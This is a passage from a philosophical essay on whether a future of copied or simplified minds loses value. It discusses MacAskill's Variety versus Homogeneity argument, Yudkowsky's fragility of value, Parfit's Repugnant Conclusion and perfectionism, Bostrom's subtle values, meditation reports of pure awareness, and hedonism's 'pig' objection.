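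*No Easy Eutopia* also argues that on any view where value increases in proportion to resources, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. The arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Hedonium would be something like the second. The officials would make it if they thought that only pleasure had value and that small, simple minds produced it with the fewest resources. They would not need to build anything like a person, with memories or plans. Officials who thought welfare also included knowledge or friendship would build something more elaborate, but they would still have reason to build the same thing each time.

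### Why standard principles favour the copies

MacAskill's comparison of two worlds shows that other views besides the total view have this result. In the world he calls Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives. Hardly any two of them are much alike in body, personality, interests or talents, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same character and life history. Homogeneity has more total welfare, higher average welfare and no inequality, so people who care about averages or equality should prefer it too.

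The Forethought essay derives this ranking from two principles that almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept. Under Pareto, if two worlds contain the same individuals, and one world is better for at least one of them and worse for none, that world is better. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, no matter who those individuals are.

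| World | Who lives there | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Ada, Ben and Cleo, with three very different lives | 98, 99, 100 |
| Variety* | The same three people with the same sorts of lives, but Ada and Ben are better off | 100, 100, 100 |
| Homogeneity | Three exact copies of Cleo | 100, 100, 100 |

1. Variety* is better for Ada and Ben than Variety and no worse for Cleo. By Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety.
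2. Variety* and Homogeneity both have three people at 100. By Anonymity, they are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

Someone who prefers Variety will probably object to the second step. Variety* and Homogeneity differ in almost everything except their welfare levels, but under Anonymity only those levels matter. MacAskill calls this assumption "formal welfarism". But giving up Anonymity may not be enough. Suppose Ada and Ben could remain the same people while living exactly as Cleo does. They would each gain and Cleo would lose nothing, so Pareto alone would favour the uniform world.

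The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises this difficulty in reverse, pointing out that moving from Homogeneity to Variety requires making somebody's life worse without making anyone else's better. In his response to readers' comments, MacAskill replies that strict Pareto would equally rule out any value in art, knowledge or the natural environment beyond their effects on people's welfare. He would keep both principles only for comparisons in which the types of experience stay the same. His reply shows that variety isn't the only proposed value that conflicts with strict Pareto, but it won't persuade those who also reject the others. *The reified referent*, for example, treats both truth and biodiversity as valuable only for their effects on experience.

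### What digital minds would change

Nobody has yet had to choose between Variety and Homogeneity with nothing else at stake. Institutions that have tried to make people alike have tended to make them worse off too, so people could oppose these efforts without deciding whether variety mattered in itself. Human biology also limits how alike people can become. Parents cannot choose a child's whole character, and even identical twins end up with different friends, jobs and memories.

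Digital minds would remove these obstacles. MacAskill points out that engineers could search through many designs for minds that produce unusually high welfare for the resources they use, copy the best one perfectly, and run the copies in enormous numbers. They could also give every copy the same inputs, so that all the copies had the same life as well as the same character.

The resources needed to design new minds would be a further reason to repeat one. Suppose designing a new kind of mind takes 100 units of resources and running a copy takes one. With 1,000 units, the officials could design one kind and run 900 copies, or design five kinds and run 500 copies in total. Even if all the kinds were equally happy, choosing five would reduce the population by almost half. The proportion lost would shrink if the officials had many more resources, because they would design each kind only once,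 but it would never quite reach zero.

Such a society would still need to repair its computers and collect energy, which might take many different skills. But this work would not necessarily preserve much variety of experience, because the officials could give it to unconscious machines, if these were good enough, or to a small number of conscious minds who looked after all the others.

### Whether a capable mind would get bored

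The officials choose repetition deliberately, but a mind might also end up with it because its designers left out a human value. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, throughout all the space it can reach.

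This is plausible because an agent can have two reasons to try new things, and one is to find something better. An agent that does not know its best option has to divide its efforts between exploring, which means looking for better options, and exploiting, which means using the best one so far. Suppose a mind has a trillion units of resources, and its favourite experience yields one unit of welfare for each. Another search would use a billion units and have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an experience 10% better. Success would add about 100 billion units of welfare, so the search would add about 100 million on average. That is a tenth of the welfare the mind would get by using the same resources on its favourite, so it should stop searching and use the rest of its resources that way.

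The other reason to try new things is that people often want novelty for its own sake, even when they don't expect to find anything better. Someone who has found a favourite novel still wants to read others. Yudkowsky thinks boredom evolved because it made our ancestors explore, and that people now value novelty whether or not it serves that purpose. A mind without this preference would stop trying new things once it no longer expected to find anything better.

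Some people reply that any capable agent would need something like boredom, because an agent that never tired of a routine would miss better methods, make no scientific discoveries and lose to agents that kept experimenting. Yudkowsky anticipates this objection and answers that most possible agents with a fixed goal would explore only as much as was efficient, then spend most of their time on the best option they had found. On his account, human boredom is only one way of getting an animal to explore.

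His answer seems right about the experiences that such an agent would produce in bulk. In a changing environment, the agent might have to keep inventing new ways to mine asteroids or repair computers, so it might never completely stop exploring. But it would not need to vary the experiences it used the asteroids to create, because the best moment for a mind of a given design would be just as pleasant when the asteroids were running out.

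Some kinds of boredom would preserve little variety. Yudkowsky observes that people don't get bored with breathing, but they would get bored with playing one level of a video game for ever, even if the colours changed slightly each time. A mind that found each new shade refreshing could fill a galaxy with almost identical games without feeling that it was repeating itself. Designers who wanted to preserve variety would need to include a preference for novelty and also decide which differences matter.

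### How exact the values would have to be

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that human values have several components, and that for some of them, losing just one would leave the future almost worthless. One of his examples is the loss of boredom. Another is a mind that enjoys the feeling of making a discovery or meeting the perfect lover but doesn't care whether it really has.

In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), the researcher Katja Grace writes that she is "not yet convinced". She suggests that people could describe value much better than they do in these stories, where typically one person forgets something obvious. A hundred people working for a hundred years might get quite close, as might a machine that learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples. She compares this with faces. Someone describing a face in words may forget to mention nostrils, but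 a system that has learned from pictures will usually produce something very like a face, even if it is slightly wrong. She also points out that an AI whose influence grew slowly would give people time to correct its values.

Grace's reply makes it look less likely that the future will become endlessly repetitive by accident. Designers who have heard of the problem can include novelty, and even a rough preference for it would rule out a single replayed moment. But if MacAskill's view of variety is right, even a future full of joyful and diverse lives could miss most of the available value. His example is a civilisation with many human-like forms of life but no minds like those an AI or an alien might have.

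*No Easy Eutopia* models this kind of fragility by multiplication. Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of five things, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and its value is the product of the scores. A future that scored 0.9 on four of them but only 0.05 on diversity would have a value of about 0.03, although its average score would be 0.73. If each score were instead drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the expected value would also be about 0.03. The model shows how a future of happy, free clones could be almost worthless. But it assumes, without giving evidence, that diversity should be one of the factors and that the scores should be multiplied rather than added. People who are content with Homogeneity would deny at least one of these assumptions.

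Many people would choose this kind of future deliberately, so more careful designers would not solve the whole problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), says that various friends of his endorse repeating the best thing, or living in a machine that provides ideal experiences without contact with reality. They have thought about boredom and decided that it doesn't matter in itself. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, giving these people what they want would destroy nearly everything of value by his standards.

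Carlsmith explains that two sets of values may recommend the same things in familiar situations but diverge when pursued to an extreme. For instance, a person who cares only about pleasure and a person who also cares about variety might both support a music festival, but if each controlled a galaxy, the first might fill it with hedonium and the second might not. Even two people who wanted hedonium might disagree about which pleasure was best, and each could regard the other's galaxy as mostly wasted. Carlsmith does not conclude that every small difference in values is disastrous. He says much more work is needed to understand when the agreement breaks down, and he expects many people to do far better with the future than a machine that wanted only paperclips.

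### When everyone chooses the same life

A uniform future could come about through free choice, without a government or a single powerful mind imposing it. MacAskill imagines future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible and all arrive at the same best life, or the same few best experiences. Each choice may be reasonable for the person who makes it.

People today would not all choose the same life, because they have different tastes and abilities. A sailor and a chess player have good reasons to live differently. But those differences might not last if people could edit their minds. If sailors were slightly happier, the chess player could acquire a love of the sea, good balance and resistance to seasickness. People attached to their existing tastes might refuse, but their descendants might be less attached to those tastes, especially if parents could choose the happiest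 temperament available for their children.

MacAskill suggests that variety could be what he calls a moral public good, something that people want for moral reasons and not only for their own benefit, but that nobody has enough reason to provide alone. Bostrom sees a similar problem in paying for the survival of minds with hobbies, but the problem with variety can arise even if nobody is poor or under threat.

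Suppose there are 1,000 people and 1,000 possible kinds of life. One kind is worth 100 points to the person who lives it, and the others are worth 99. Everyone also cares a little about variety, and adds 0.01 points to their score for each kind of life that somebody lives. If everyone chooses the best life, each person's score is 100.01. Anyone who switches to another life on their own gives up one point to gain 0.01, so nobody switches. If they agree to live one life of each kind, 999 people score the outcome at 99 + 10 = 109, and the other scores it at 110. Everyone prefers this to the uniform world, but nobody could bring it about alone.

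Everyone in this example prefers the change, so a defender of variety does not have to claim that a change nobody prefers can improve the world. This makes the case for coordination much easier to accept than the claim that Variety is better than Homogeneity, but the case depends on people caring about variety. If the 1,000 people didn't, the uniform outcome would be exactly what they wanted, and they would have no reason to coordinate. The argument therefore works best before people have edited their tastes, while enough of them still want others to live differently.

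### Copies of whole communities

The argument so far assumes that copies of the best-off person would have the same welfare as the original. A commenter on the Forethought essay doubts this. Suppose Cleo's life in Variety is so good partly because she is married to Ben. Homogeneity contains only copies of Cleo, so there is no Ben. If each copy believes she is married to Ben, she is wrong about one of the most important things in her life. If she knows the truth, she has lost her marriage and has only copies of herself for company.

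Whether this makes her worse off depends on what welfare is. If welfare consists only of how experiences feel, a perfect illusion of Ben is as good for her as the real Ben. But isolated copies would have less welfare than the original if welfare also includes real relationships or contact with reality, or if it consists in getting what one wants and Cleo wants the real Ben. The derivation from Pareto and Anonymity would still be valid, but a world of isolated Cleos would not be an example of Homogeneity as MacAskill defines it.

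The officials could respond by copying a larger unit. Another commenter, writing under MacAskill's response to comments, points out that even if relationships require people who differ from each other, one could copy whole communities, including an improved version of the entire Earth. The commenter finds this far less troubling than copies of one person, and not obviously worse than a more diverse universe. It would also lose far fewer kinds of experience, since each copy could include nearly every broad kind that exists now, such as music, grief, jokes, childhood and old age.

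But officials who wanted as much welfare as possible might choose a unit much smaller than the Earth. They would look for the community that used the fewest resources while still having real relationships and very happy people. This might be a city, a village, or even one devoted couple in a small simulated house, with enough real news from outside to avoid deceiving them. A richer theory of welfare would rule out the sugar cube and probably the isolated Cleo, but how much more it would preserve depends on which goods it includes and how many people are needed to provide them.

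### People who would accept one kind

Some people reject this worry. Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better, and cites Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that what matters is how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at. The uniform world may seem dull to a reader looking at it from outside, but the copies don't find it dull, since each of them lives only one life.

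Paolo Lammens, in a comment on Forethought's announcement of the view, suggests that people go wrong here because they imagine being bored in Homogeneity. But boredom would lower the inhabitants' welfare, which is by assumption at least as high as in Variety. Someone who prefers Variety because Homogeneity sounds tedious has therefore counted the tedium twice. Lammens adds that people may be unable to imagine an endlessly repeated experience that never gets worse, because nothing in human life is like that.

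This is a good reason to distrust a quick reaction to the example, but it is a weaker objection to someone who understands that nobody is bored and still regrets that Ada's and Ben's ways of living do not exist. They may be wrong about value, but not because they are double counting.

David Pearce, who hopes that biotechnology will abolish suffering, shows that one can aim for extreme happiness without making everyone the same. He proposes that future minds run on "gradients of bliss", so that people would always feel wonderful but some things would feel better than others. A person whose worst day was better than anybody's best day now could still prefer one friend's company to another's, notice that a plan was going badly, and be moved by one symphony more than the next. These differences would guide behaviour as pleasure and pain do today. Such minds would lose the painful kinds of experience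 but could keep a great many others, whereas hedonium has only the maximum level of pleasure and no differences between experiences.

A strict total utilitarian would still say that hedonium was a better use of the resources if it produced more welfare. Pearce's compromise is to confine hedonium to the space outside the region where such differentiated minds live. The utilitarian might lose very little under this compromise. *No Easy Eutopia* puts the number of galaxies that humanity could affect at 20 billion. If people kept one for varied lives and converted the others, and if all galaxies had similar resources, all but one part in 20 billion of the resources would still go to hedonium. Those who want many kinds of experience to continue would have a whole galaxy. They might still think that most of the universe had gone to waste, and they would depend on whoever controlled the other galaxies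 to leave theirs alone.

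## Whether simple pleasures can replace rich and subtle ones

Whether those galaxies would go to waste depends partly on whether simple pleasures can replace richer ones, a question that arises even if variety has no value. Suppose the officials can replace each hour that people spend listening to music with many hours of a simpler pleasure, such as lying in a warm bath. On the total view, the replacement is better if it contains more welfare overall. If an hour of music contains a thousand times as much welfare as an hour in the bath, then 1,001 hours in the bath are better than one hour of music, and enough baths are better than all the music anyone has ever heard. Other people think no amount of bathing could make up for the end of music.

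### Mill's judges

The best-known argument that quantity cannot always make up for quality comes from John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). The earlier utilitarian Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity, duration and similar features. Mill thought that pleasures also differed in quality, and he proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. If almost all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is of higher quality. Mill expected these people to choose the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination over those of bodily sensation. He observed that few people would agree to become an animal, even if promised every pleasure an animal can have.

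Mill's test of which pleasures are better relies on the preferences of people who know both kinds. Many such people still spend their evenings on the lower pleasures. Mill thought they had lost their capacity for the higher ones through lack of use. This may be true of some of them, but if choosing a lower pleasure disqualifies someone as a judge, the test can only favor the higher pleasures.

It is also doubtful whether anyone can know both pleasures in the way the test requires. A person who tries to imagine being a pig will probably imagine how bored a person would be in a sty. An upload could have engineers switch off its sense of humour for a year. During that year, it might see no point in jokes. Afterwards, with its sense of humour restored, it might remember the year as bleaker than it had been. The same mind could therefore give different verdicts depending on when it was asked.

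No judge has tried the best simple pleasures that technology could produce, either. Bostrom, interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), calls raw pleasure intellectually uninteresting but says it might be the most important thing in a good future. He suggests that people who look down on it might easily change their minds if they could sample the pleasures that would be available. If he is right, Mill's test could favour hedonium. That result would be hard to interpret too, because a strong enough drug can make people want it whether or not it is good for them.

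### A century of ecstasy

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1986) raises Mill's question with a choice between two futures for one person. In the Century of Ecstasy, the person would live for another hundred years, all of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, they would live forever and nothing bad would happen to them, but the only good things would be muzak (bland background music) and potatoes.

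If the value of both lives can be measured on one scale, the eternity must eventually be worth more than the century. Suppose the century is worth a million points and each drab day is worth one. The eternity would overtake it after a million days, or about 2,700 years. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, thought that every comparison of quality must come down to quantity. Parfit disagrees, because although he accepts that each drab day would have some value for him, he holds that no amount of this value could be as good for him as the century. He prefers the century, and expects many other people to do so.

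Some people may prefer the century because they mistakenly imagine the Drab Eternity as boring. Venkatesh (2020), in *Repugnance and Perfection*, points out that a person with normal human psychology would find a life of muzak and potatoes extremely boring, whereas the example requires that life to be constantly good. The person in the Drab Eternity must therefore have a different psychology, and it is hard to imagine such a life without adding the boredom back in. This weakens the example as evidence, although someone might still prefer the century after correcting for this mistake.

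### From A to Z

Parfit then compares whole populations. World A has, say, ten billion people with excellent lives. World B has twice as many people, each worse off than the people in A but with more than half as much welfare. World C differs from B in the same way, and so on to Z. On the total view, each world is better than the one before it. Suppose each step doubles the population and reduces welfare per person to 60% of its previous level. After the twenty-five steps from A to Z, each person has less than a three-hundred-thousandth of the welfare of a person in A, but there are about 34 million times as many people, so total welfare is about 95 times as great.

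Parfit calls this result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Lives in his version of Z are drab but painless, and muzak and potatoes are again the only pleasures. He notes that the world's limited resources would prevent anyone from producing Z instead of A, but thinks a moral principle should still give the right answer about this case.

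The simplest response is to reject the total view. Parfit argues that this is not enough, because one can reach the same conclusion without it.

1. In a world called A+, humans have settled one planet besides their own. There are ten billion people in two groups, and even the worse-off group has an extremely high quality of life. In Alpha, both of these groups are better off, at level 105, and thousands of other planets are home to people at level 45, whose lives are well worth living. The planets are too far apart for anyone to help anyone else, so the inequality is not unjust. It is hard to believe that it would be better if the people at level 45 had never existed and everybody else were worse off. Alpha therefore seems better than A+.
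2. In Beta, the best-off people lose a little compared with Alpha, while an equally large group of worse-off people gain much more. Beta therefore seems better than Alpha.
3. Repeating these two kinds of step leads eventually to Omega 100, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.
4. If each world is better than the one before, Omega 100 is better than A+.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step makes things worse. Parfit sees little hope of resisting the move to Alpha, so he looks for a problem with the transfers.

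### What the loss of Mozart would cost

The argument so far has been only about how well off people are. Parfit proposes looking at what disappears along the way. He uses "the best things in life" to mean the best creative activities, aesthetic experiences and personal relationships, and whatever else does most to make life worth living. Suppose the world loses Mozart's music in the move from Alpha to Beta, and Haydn's in the move to Gamma. It then loses Venice, and then Verona, until only muzak and potatoes are left by Omega 100.

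Parfit suggests that when one of these best things disappears, the outcome can be worse overall, even if the change brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. He calls this view perfectionism. It has to apply near the start of the series, because close to Omega 100 the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero*, and nobody could plausibly justify withholding great benefits from the worst-off people to save that.

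Parfit's claim is about what disappears from the world, not the harm to people who used to enjoy it. The best-off people lose only a little in the move to Beta, because they miss a few performances of Mozart but hear many more of Haydn. Parfit also cares more about whether the best things occur at all than about how often they occur. If people in B heard good music only a few times in their lives, but it was better than any music in A, he would stop believing that B was worse. If everyone in Z had one of the best experiences once and then went back to muzak, he would find Z less repugnant, but he would still find it hard to believe that Z was better than a world of ten billion excellent lives.

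Parfit comes close to the worry about simplification when he says that people who fear overpopulation are partly concerned about "the disappearance from the world of the kinds of experience and activity" that matter most. He finds Z hard to accept for two reasons. Its people have lives barely worth living, and most of the good things are gone. Only the second reason applies to the contented workers described at the start, because they are happy. Someone appalled by Z might be reacting mostly to the low welfare, so their reaction doesn't show that the workers' future would be nearly as bad.

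Parfit's view also looks elitist. He distinguishes his perfectionism from what he calls Elitism, the view that the condition of the best-off people matters most, and considers only Elitism morally monstrous. But the two views have the same implication in the move from Alpha to Beta. Somebody at level 45 has to go without a far better life, and it may be little comfort to them that the aim is to preserve Mozart's music rather than to benefit its listeners. Parfit also rejects any view that ranks preventing great suffering wholly below the best things in life, and he can avoid this problem only because nobody in his examples suffers greatly.

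The examples of Mozart, Haydn, Venice and Verona may add to the impression of elitism, because they reflect the tastes of a particular class of European. This problem is easier to fix, since a perfectionist worried about future minds could defend friendship, humour and grief without relying on examples from high culture. Parfit himself includes personal relationships among the best things, and in a 2016 paper that Venkatesh quotes, he adds being a good person and bringing up one's children well.

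### Where to draw the line

Parfit has another doubt that he finds harder to answer. Music varies smoothly in quality from Mozart to muzak, though the two seem to belong to different categories. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and so on. Friendships and other activities vary just as smoothly. Suppose fifty small steps separate Mozart from muzak, and at each step two hours of the slightly worse music are better than one hour of the slightly better music. Then about a million billion hours of muzak are better than one hour of Mozart. To avoid this conclusion, a perfectionist has to say that at some step no amount of the slightly worse music is better than one hour of the slightly better music, although the two kinds sound almost equally good.

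Parfit admits that this conflicts with the choices most people would make about their own lives, and says that perfectionism "seems to me, at times, crazy". He keeps it as a possible answer because he does not see how else to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. (MacAskill and Tarsney's Saturation View offers a different way out.)

One can state the perfectionist view precisely by giving each life two scores. Venkatesh describes such a theory, which the philosopher Teruji Thomas calls "total lexic utilitarianism". It ranks populations by their total first scores and uses their total second scores only to break ties. If a life with music scores (1, 50) and a drab life scores (0, 5), a trillion drab lives total (0, 5 trillion), which is still worse than a single life with music. The theory is consistent, but it requires a point between excellent lives and drab ones where the first score falls to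 zero. Thomas doubts that such a point exists.

The philosopher James Griffin, whom Venkatesh also quotes, suggests a more natural stopping point, where people lose the capacity to appreciate beauty, form deep relationships or accomplish anything beyond staying alive. The difference between having such a capacity and lacking it seems much more important than the difference between Mozart and Haydn. This stopping point also fits the contented workers, who have no capacity for musical experience at all, rather than a taste for worse composers. But capacities can fade gradually too. One generation might laugh at most jokes, the next at slightly fewer, and a later one at only a single joke.

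It may help to say that the boundary is vague. Some men are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Parfit warns that his argument differs from such puzzles because each step is supposed to make things better, not merely make no difference. A perfectionist can use vagueness to explain why nobody can point to the bad step, but must still deny that every step is an improvement. In his 2016 paper, Parfit appeals only to great losses, such as the end of all art, science, love and friendship. This is more plausible than a claim about Mozart, but the difficulty remains because great losses can happen gradually.

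Applied to simplification, this means premise 3 is easier to defend when an engineer deletes a capacity all at once than when it wears away over a thousand generations. The result might be the same either way, so it would be odd if the speed mattered so much. Perhaps people who judge the steps one at a time overlook small losses that they would care about if they saw them together. Or perhaps people who judge the whole change exaggerate the loss because they imagine it happening all at once.

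### Bad lives with good things in them

Parfit's Z combines low welfare with the loss of nearly everything good. Venkatesh points out that low welfare does not require this loss, because a life can contain wonderful things and still be barely worth living if it contains almost as much suffering. Cinderella, for example, is miserable for a long time and then happy, while the biblical Job, if one ignores the end of his story, is happy first and then miserable. In Venkatesh's favorite example, everyone has an excellent life despite a chronic illness, because the water supply contains painkillers. The dose then gradually falls as the population grows. By the end, people still have the same art and friendships, but pain spoils their enjoyment so much that each life is only just worth living.

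A world like this can contain everything a perfectionist wants, and probably more of it, because it has more people. Venkatesh suggests that a thousand times as many writers with Shakespeare's gifts would influence each other and write better plays as well as more of them. He therefore distinguishes two versions of the Repugnant Conclusion. The weaker version is that for any population with excellent lives, *some* larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The stronger version is that *every* kind of life barely worth living, including the drab kind, would be better in large enough numbers. Perfectionism gives a reason to reject the stronger version, but it supports the weaker one, which would follow if the best things in life were all that mattered.

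This is a problem for Parfit, who wanted to avoid both versions. It is less of a problem for someone who cares about simplification, because a world of people in chronic pain who still write plays and fall in love has not been simplified. Such a person can reject the drab world without deciding how many people there should be. But they may have to prefer the world of chronic pain to one full of contented workers. Venkatesh notes that a moderate perfectionist could avoid this by giving more weight to suffering or to average welfare, though the perfectionism would then be "very modest".

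### What "subtle" adds

A rich experience need not be subtle. The sound of a brass band at close range has a lot in it but is hard to miss. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024), about how people might live once machines can do everything better than they can, discusses what he calls quiet or subtle values. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, he compares them to stars, which are still there during the day but hidden by the sun's brightness. The sun stands for urgent needs, such as fighting injustice and preventing pain. If people took care of all these needs, they could give more weight to quieter things, such as honouring their ancestors, keeping up traditions and giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares this to pupils widening at night.

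Bostrom is mainly talking about reasons for doing things, but the comparison also works for some experiences. Nostalgia is a faint, mixed feeling that someone with a toothache will hardly notice. It also depends on detail, since a person has to remember a particular kitchen or summer. A designer looking for the most intense pleasures would remove nostalgia early, and so would one looking for pleasures that a small mind could have.

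Intense pleasure can drown out a subtle experience just as pain can. Bostrom expects people in his utopia to be capable of extreme pleasure, and he would attach it to "experience texture", his term for complex mental content such as contemplating beauty or understanding a truth. This might work well for a sunset but would work less well for dry humour. A dry remark is funny partly because the speaker gives no sign of joking and the listener is only slightly amused. If the same remark produced ecstasy, the listener would be having a different experience, and probably wouldn't call it dry. A mind that is always blissful may therefore be unable to have some subtle kinds of experience, even if its designers leave every other capacity in place.

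That makes subtle experiences easy to lose, but it does not make them valuable. A slight itch is faint too, and a headache can be finely detailed. Bostrom's comparison also does not show that quiet values could outweigh a large amount of pleasure, since he expects them to matter more after the loud ones have been satisfied. In a review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) notices a similar gap. Bostrom suggests that very rich experiences might make up for a lack of meaning in a utopian life, but he does not explain how to weigh different sources of value against each other. Without such an account, we cannot say how much bliss would make up for losing dry humor.

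### Simple states that people value

Some people who know rich experiences well also seek out extremely simple ones. Meditators in several traditions describe "pure awareness", in which they are aware of being aware and of little or nothing else. In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) surveyed people who said they had experienced it, asking each of them 92 questions about one particular episode. Most of the 1,403 usable responses came from regular meditators. Gamma and Metzinger used a statistical analysis to group the answers into twelve factors, one of which they named "Peace, Bliss and Silence". They suspect that the simplest conscious experience may lack any sense of time, place, agency or self.

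*The Elephant and the Blind* (Metzinger, 2024) collects more than 500 reports from the same project. One person compares the experience to fresh snow, and another says it was as if the pause between thoughts grew very long, "but without waiting". Metzinger believes societies should deliberately cultivate valuable states of mind, and that pure awareness could be central to this.

If richness is the amount of information in an experience, pure awareness must be among the least rich experiences. Yet some people value it more than almost anything else they have felt. They also seem to meet Mill's requirement for judging between pleasures, because they know both this state and ordinary life. A perfectionist could reasonably count pure awareness among the best things in life, but would then have to admit that some of the best things are very simple.

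The survey doesn't show that a world of only pure awareness would be as good as the present one. The respondents had mostly sought these states out, and many heard about the survey through other meditators, so they are not a random sample of people who have tried meditation. They typically meditated once a day for about half an hour and then went back to their ordinary lives, which suggests that they wanted pure awareness in addition to other experiences. Some of its value may come from the contrast with a busy mind, or from its effect on the rest of the day. The survey also allowed for pure awareness alongside thoughts and perceptions, so not every episode was empty of them.

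Having little content does not make an experience good either. *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience* lists other situations in which experience has reduced content, including falling asleep, sensory deprivation and waking from an anaesthetic. Few people would want to remain forever in the state of waking from an anaesthetic. How rich or simple an experience is therefore seems a poor guide to its value on its own, and someone who objects to the contented workers' future needs to explain what was good about the particular things the workers lost.

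### Whether people overrate what they know

People may value music and humour so highly partly because they already have them. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, discuss evidence for status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one study, Californian electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers already had a much more reliable supply than others. About 60% of the group with the more reliable supply chose to keep their own arrangement, and so did about 58% of the group with the less reliable supply. Fewer than 6% of each group chose the other group's arrangement. People who can hear music and workers who cannot might be equally attached to their own kind of mind, and if so, neither group's attachment would show which kind was better.

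Bostrom and Ord propose detecting this bias by asking someone who opposes changing a quantity in one direction whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level is better than those on either side of it. A quantity that can vary widely will usually have few such levels, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them. In their example, people who oppose raising intelligence rarely want to lower it either.

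A person who values richness can often pass this test. They would hate to lose their ear for music and would be glad to have a better one, because they think more richness is better than less, not that the present level is ideal. But this commits them to thinking that human experience now is poor compared with what it could be, and they may have to accept losing some familiar kinds of experience in exchange for much richer ones. Someone who wanted to keep exactly the present kinds, and would refuse a new one as good as humour, would have a position that is harder to defend.

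People might say that losing humour or gaining a new capacity would turn them into somebody else. Bostrom and Ord take this possibility seriously for very large enhancements, though they point out that children change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them. Adding a capacity also threatens a person's identity less than removing one does. Bostrom argues in *Transhumanist Values* (2005) that if a person keeps their most important memories, activities and feelings, extra capacities would not easily end that person's existence. Worries about identity are therefore a better reason to avoid losing humour than to avoid gaining a new capacity.

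Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less conclusive for drastic changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Turning humans into the contented workers would be about as drastic as a change can be. The test is also harder to apply to kinds of experience than to intelligence, because they may not lie on a single scale. Deleting humour, for example, has no exact opposite in the way that lowering intelligence does.

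One can also argue against the view that simplification is harmless by considering the reverse change. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music, humour or the rest of what Mill called the higher pleasures. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter should say that the new capacities would be worth having only if they led, directly or indirectly, to more pleasure or less pain. This position is consistent, but many people would find it hard to accept, although they would all be judging with human minds.

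### Kinds of experience that nobody has had

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom argues that humans can reach only "a minute subspace" of the possible ways of living, feeling and thinking. Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy, and humans may be similarly unable to understand those of minds with greater capacities. Some animals already have senses that humans lack, such as sonar and magnetic orientation, and engineers might add others, such as infrared vision. He sees no reason to think that a sense of humour and an appreciation of music are the only special faculties a mind could have.

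Nobody knows that the unexplored kinds of experience are better. But if there are very many of them, it would be surprising if the best were all among the few that evolution happened to give humans. Some of the kinds that people most fear losing may turn out to be fairly ordinary. Parfit's list of the best things in life might then leave out better things that no human has experienced.

Bostrom still thinks these unknown experiences could be valuable by people's present standards. He uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition, in which your values are the things you would want to want if you knew them perfectly from experience and thought about them as clearly as you could. People can therefore have values they do not yet know about. Like Mill's test, this definition relies on someone who knows what is being judged, and no such person exists for most possible kinds of experience.

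The same ignorance is a reason not to settle on a simple pleasure early. Officials who filled twenty billion galaxies with the best experience they knew of would have chosen it from a very small sample, and their choice might be no better than one a chimpanzee would make. They would do better to explore first. But like Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, they would stop exploring once they were confident they had found the best experience, unless repeating it was worth less than having it for the first time.

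## Whether repeating an experience adds value

An experience can be repeated within one mind, as when one person has the same pleasure on a thousand days, or across many, as when a thousand people have it once each. Someone could think that repetition reduces value in only one of these cases. The case of one person is easier to judge, because the only question is how good the life is for the person who lives it.

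### The pig's life

Hedonism about wellbeing is the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes for them. An old objection is that this view would suit pigs better than people. The philosopher Fred Feldman's version describes a man called Porky who lives in a pigsty and spends all his time in sexual activity with the pigs. He enjoys it greatly. He has no human friends and knows nothing of interest, but he never gets hurt, ill, lonely or bored. Most people think a normal human life is better than Porky's, however long his lasts. A hedonist who simply adds up pleasure has to say that Porky's life is better if it lasts long enough. If a normal person gets 100 units of pleasure a day for eighty years and Porky gets one unit a day, his total passes theirs after 8,000 years.

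Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, gives hedonists two answers. The first is that bodily pleasures are easy to notice but may not be the most pleasurable. They usually have a definite location in the body and come on suddenly, and paying attention to them often makes them better. The pleasures of love and learning build up slowly, spread through a person's whole experience and require attention to something else, so there may be much more to them than people notice. Choi, in *Avoiding the Swine*, replies that if the slower pleasures felt better, people would probably want them more, but many people's strongest desires are for things like sex and drugs. Even if Bramble is right, Porky's total pleasure still overtakes a normal person's, only later. If the normal person gets 1,000 units a day, this takes Porky 80,000 years.

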